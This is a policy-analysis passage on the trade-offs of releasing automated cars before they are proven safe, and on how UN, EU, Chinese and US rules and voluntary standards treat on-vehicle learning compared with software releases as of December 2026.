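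### Whether to release imperfect cars

If automated cars can't be proven safe before release, one option is to release them anyway and let them improve. RAND's best-known argument for this is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves. They used a model to compare two policies: releasing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives over the long run under every set of assumptions they tried, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. In the model, cars become safer sooner because they gain experience on the road.

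A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose automated cars take over a tenth of US driving, which at the human rate involves about 3,700 deaths a year. If they are released now, they are 10 percent safer than human drivers for five years and 90 percent safer after that. If they are kept off the road, they take ten years to become 90 percent safer and are released then. Over 15 years, early release saves about 18,300 more lives than waiting. But if road experience doesn't speed up improvement, the advantage falls to about 3,700 lives. If the cars are 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers for the first ten years, early release leads to about 3,700 more deaths than waiting.

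Statistics can't show in advance which of these cases applies. By RAND's method, it takes about five billion miles of driving to show that a car 20 percent safer than human drivers is in fact safer. The same formula gives 22 billion miles for a car 10 percent safer, or more than 200 years at two million miles a week. A regulator who set the threshold at 10 percent would have to rely on indirect evidence.

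Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that being "safer than a human driver" is not enough. One concern is that total risk can fall while some people's risk rises. For example, automated cars could cut total deaths from 100 to 80 but raise pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30, making passengers safer while putting pedestrians in more danger. They also argue that a good average safety record does not excuse negligent driving, and that a company needs to follow the industry's safety standards before it can credibly predict a net improvement.

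The question of consent is older than automated cars. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier quotes a comparison with medicine, where a company can't avoid the rules for testing a cancer drug by arguing that patients would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling. The University of York describes the argument from overall benefit as close to average utilitarianism, which judges a policy by its average result rather than by who is harmed.

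The case for early release assumes that the system will improve, and this is its weakest part. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learning system may make its failure rate fluctuate without clearly falling. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with an update, and its freeway fault returned after one. The case is stronger for releases, which a company can compare with the deployed version and withdraw, than for on-vehicle learning.

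### The rules in December 2026

Most rules are written for releases, and few directly address on-vehicle learning. Where a rule doesn't address it, the second column gives the practical effect.

| Rule | On-vehicle learning | What triggers a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156, on software updates | Ignored, but hard to reconcile with its version records | An update that affects an approved system |
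| UN Regulation 185, on automated driving (not yet in force) | Depends on the manufacturer's safety case | A change that affects the approved type |
| EU AI Act | Permitted within limits set in advance, but these provisions don't apply directly to cars | A substantial modification |
| China's rules on over-the-air updates | No practical route for automated driving | Any update to automated driving at Level 3 or above |
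| US federal law | Ignored | Nothing, as there is no approval before sale |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Permitted if the safety argument covers it | Nothing in law, as both are voluntary |

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) applies in countries that use the UN's system of *type approval*, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. It defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. According to the software company itemis, manufacturers must have a certified process for managing updates and must assess how each update, including any installed by cable in a workshop, affects existing approvals. If an update affects an approved system, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one, according to slides by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. National registration law may add conditions for cars already on the road.

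The regulation has no procedure for weights that change inside the car, because they are not a package. It also requires manufacturers to record which software versions belong to an approval, along with data such as checksums for verifying them. A policy that updated itself would no longer match its record after the first drive. A manufacturer could perhaps keep the learning part outside the approved systems, but could hardly do so if it steers the car.

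The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must operate a safety management system and present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A companion regulation is meant for countries such as the US and China, which don't use UN type approval. It requires virtual, track and road tests, as well as monitoring and reporting after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

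Regulation 185, the version for type approval, is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July. The draft counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of being notified, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. A company that wanted its cars to learn on the road under these rules would have to argue that every policy they might learn is safe, rather than only the one policy in a release.

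The EU's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in addressing systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. A provider could define in advance a following distance that varies between two and three seconds, but not an open-ended search for better driving. Article 15 requires providers to guard against feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

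However, Article 2 excludes vehicles under EU type-approval law from most of the Act. The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements include Article 15 but not the exemption for changes defined in advance, so carmakers can't rely on that exemption.

China controls updates most directly. A 2022 notice from its industry ministry requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the ministry and to get its approval before updating automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the car drives itself under certain conditions. A 2025 notice tightened supervision and barred companies from using updates to conceal defects. Since January 2026, a mandatory national standard, GB 44496, has applied requirements similar to those of Regulation 156 to new vehicle types. If a car learned overnight, its manufacturer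 would have no finished update to submit, so on-vehicle learning at Level 3 or above has no practical route to approval.

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard sets a test for the driving policy. A company can therefore install a retrained policy across its fleet without NHTSA's approval. The agency acts when it finds a safety defect, and the company must report a recall even if it has already fixed the fault with a software update, as Waymo did with its school-bus hotfix. States can be stricter, and in California a company needs the DMV's permission to move driverless cars onto freeways even if the software stays the same.

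ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's older safety standards to AI, and Salako and Muhammad describe it as guidance for building convincing safety claims. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case and requires companies to argue that changes to machine learning after deployment don't compromise safety. Bishop and colleagues note that companies also update the case with evidence from operation. Updating the case this way suits a self-evolving system better than a single approval before sale. But people can update a safety case only as fast as they can review the evidence, and a car that learns as it drives could change its policy again before they finish reviewing the previous change.
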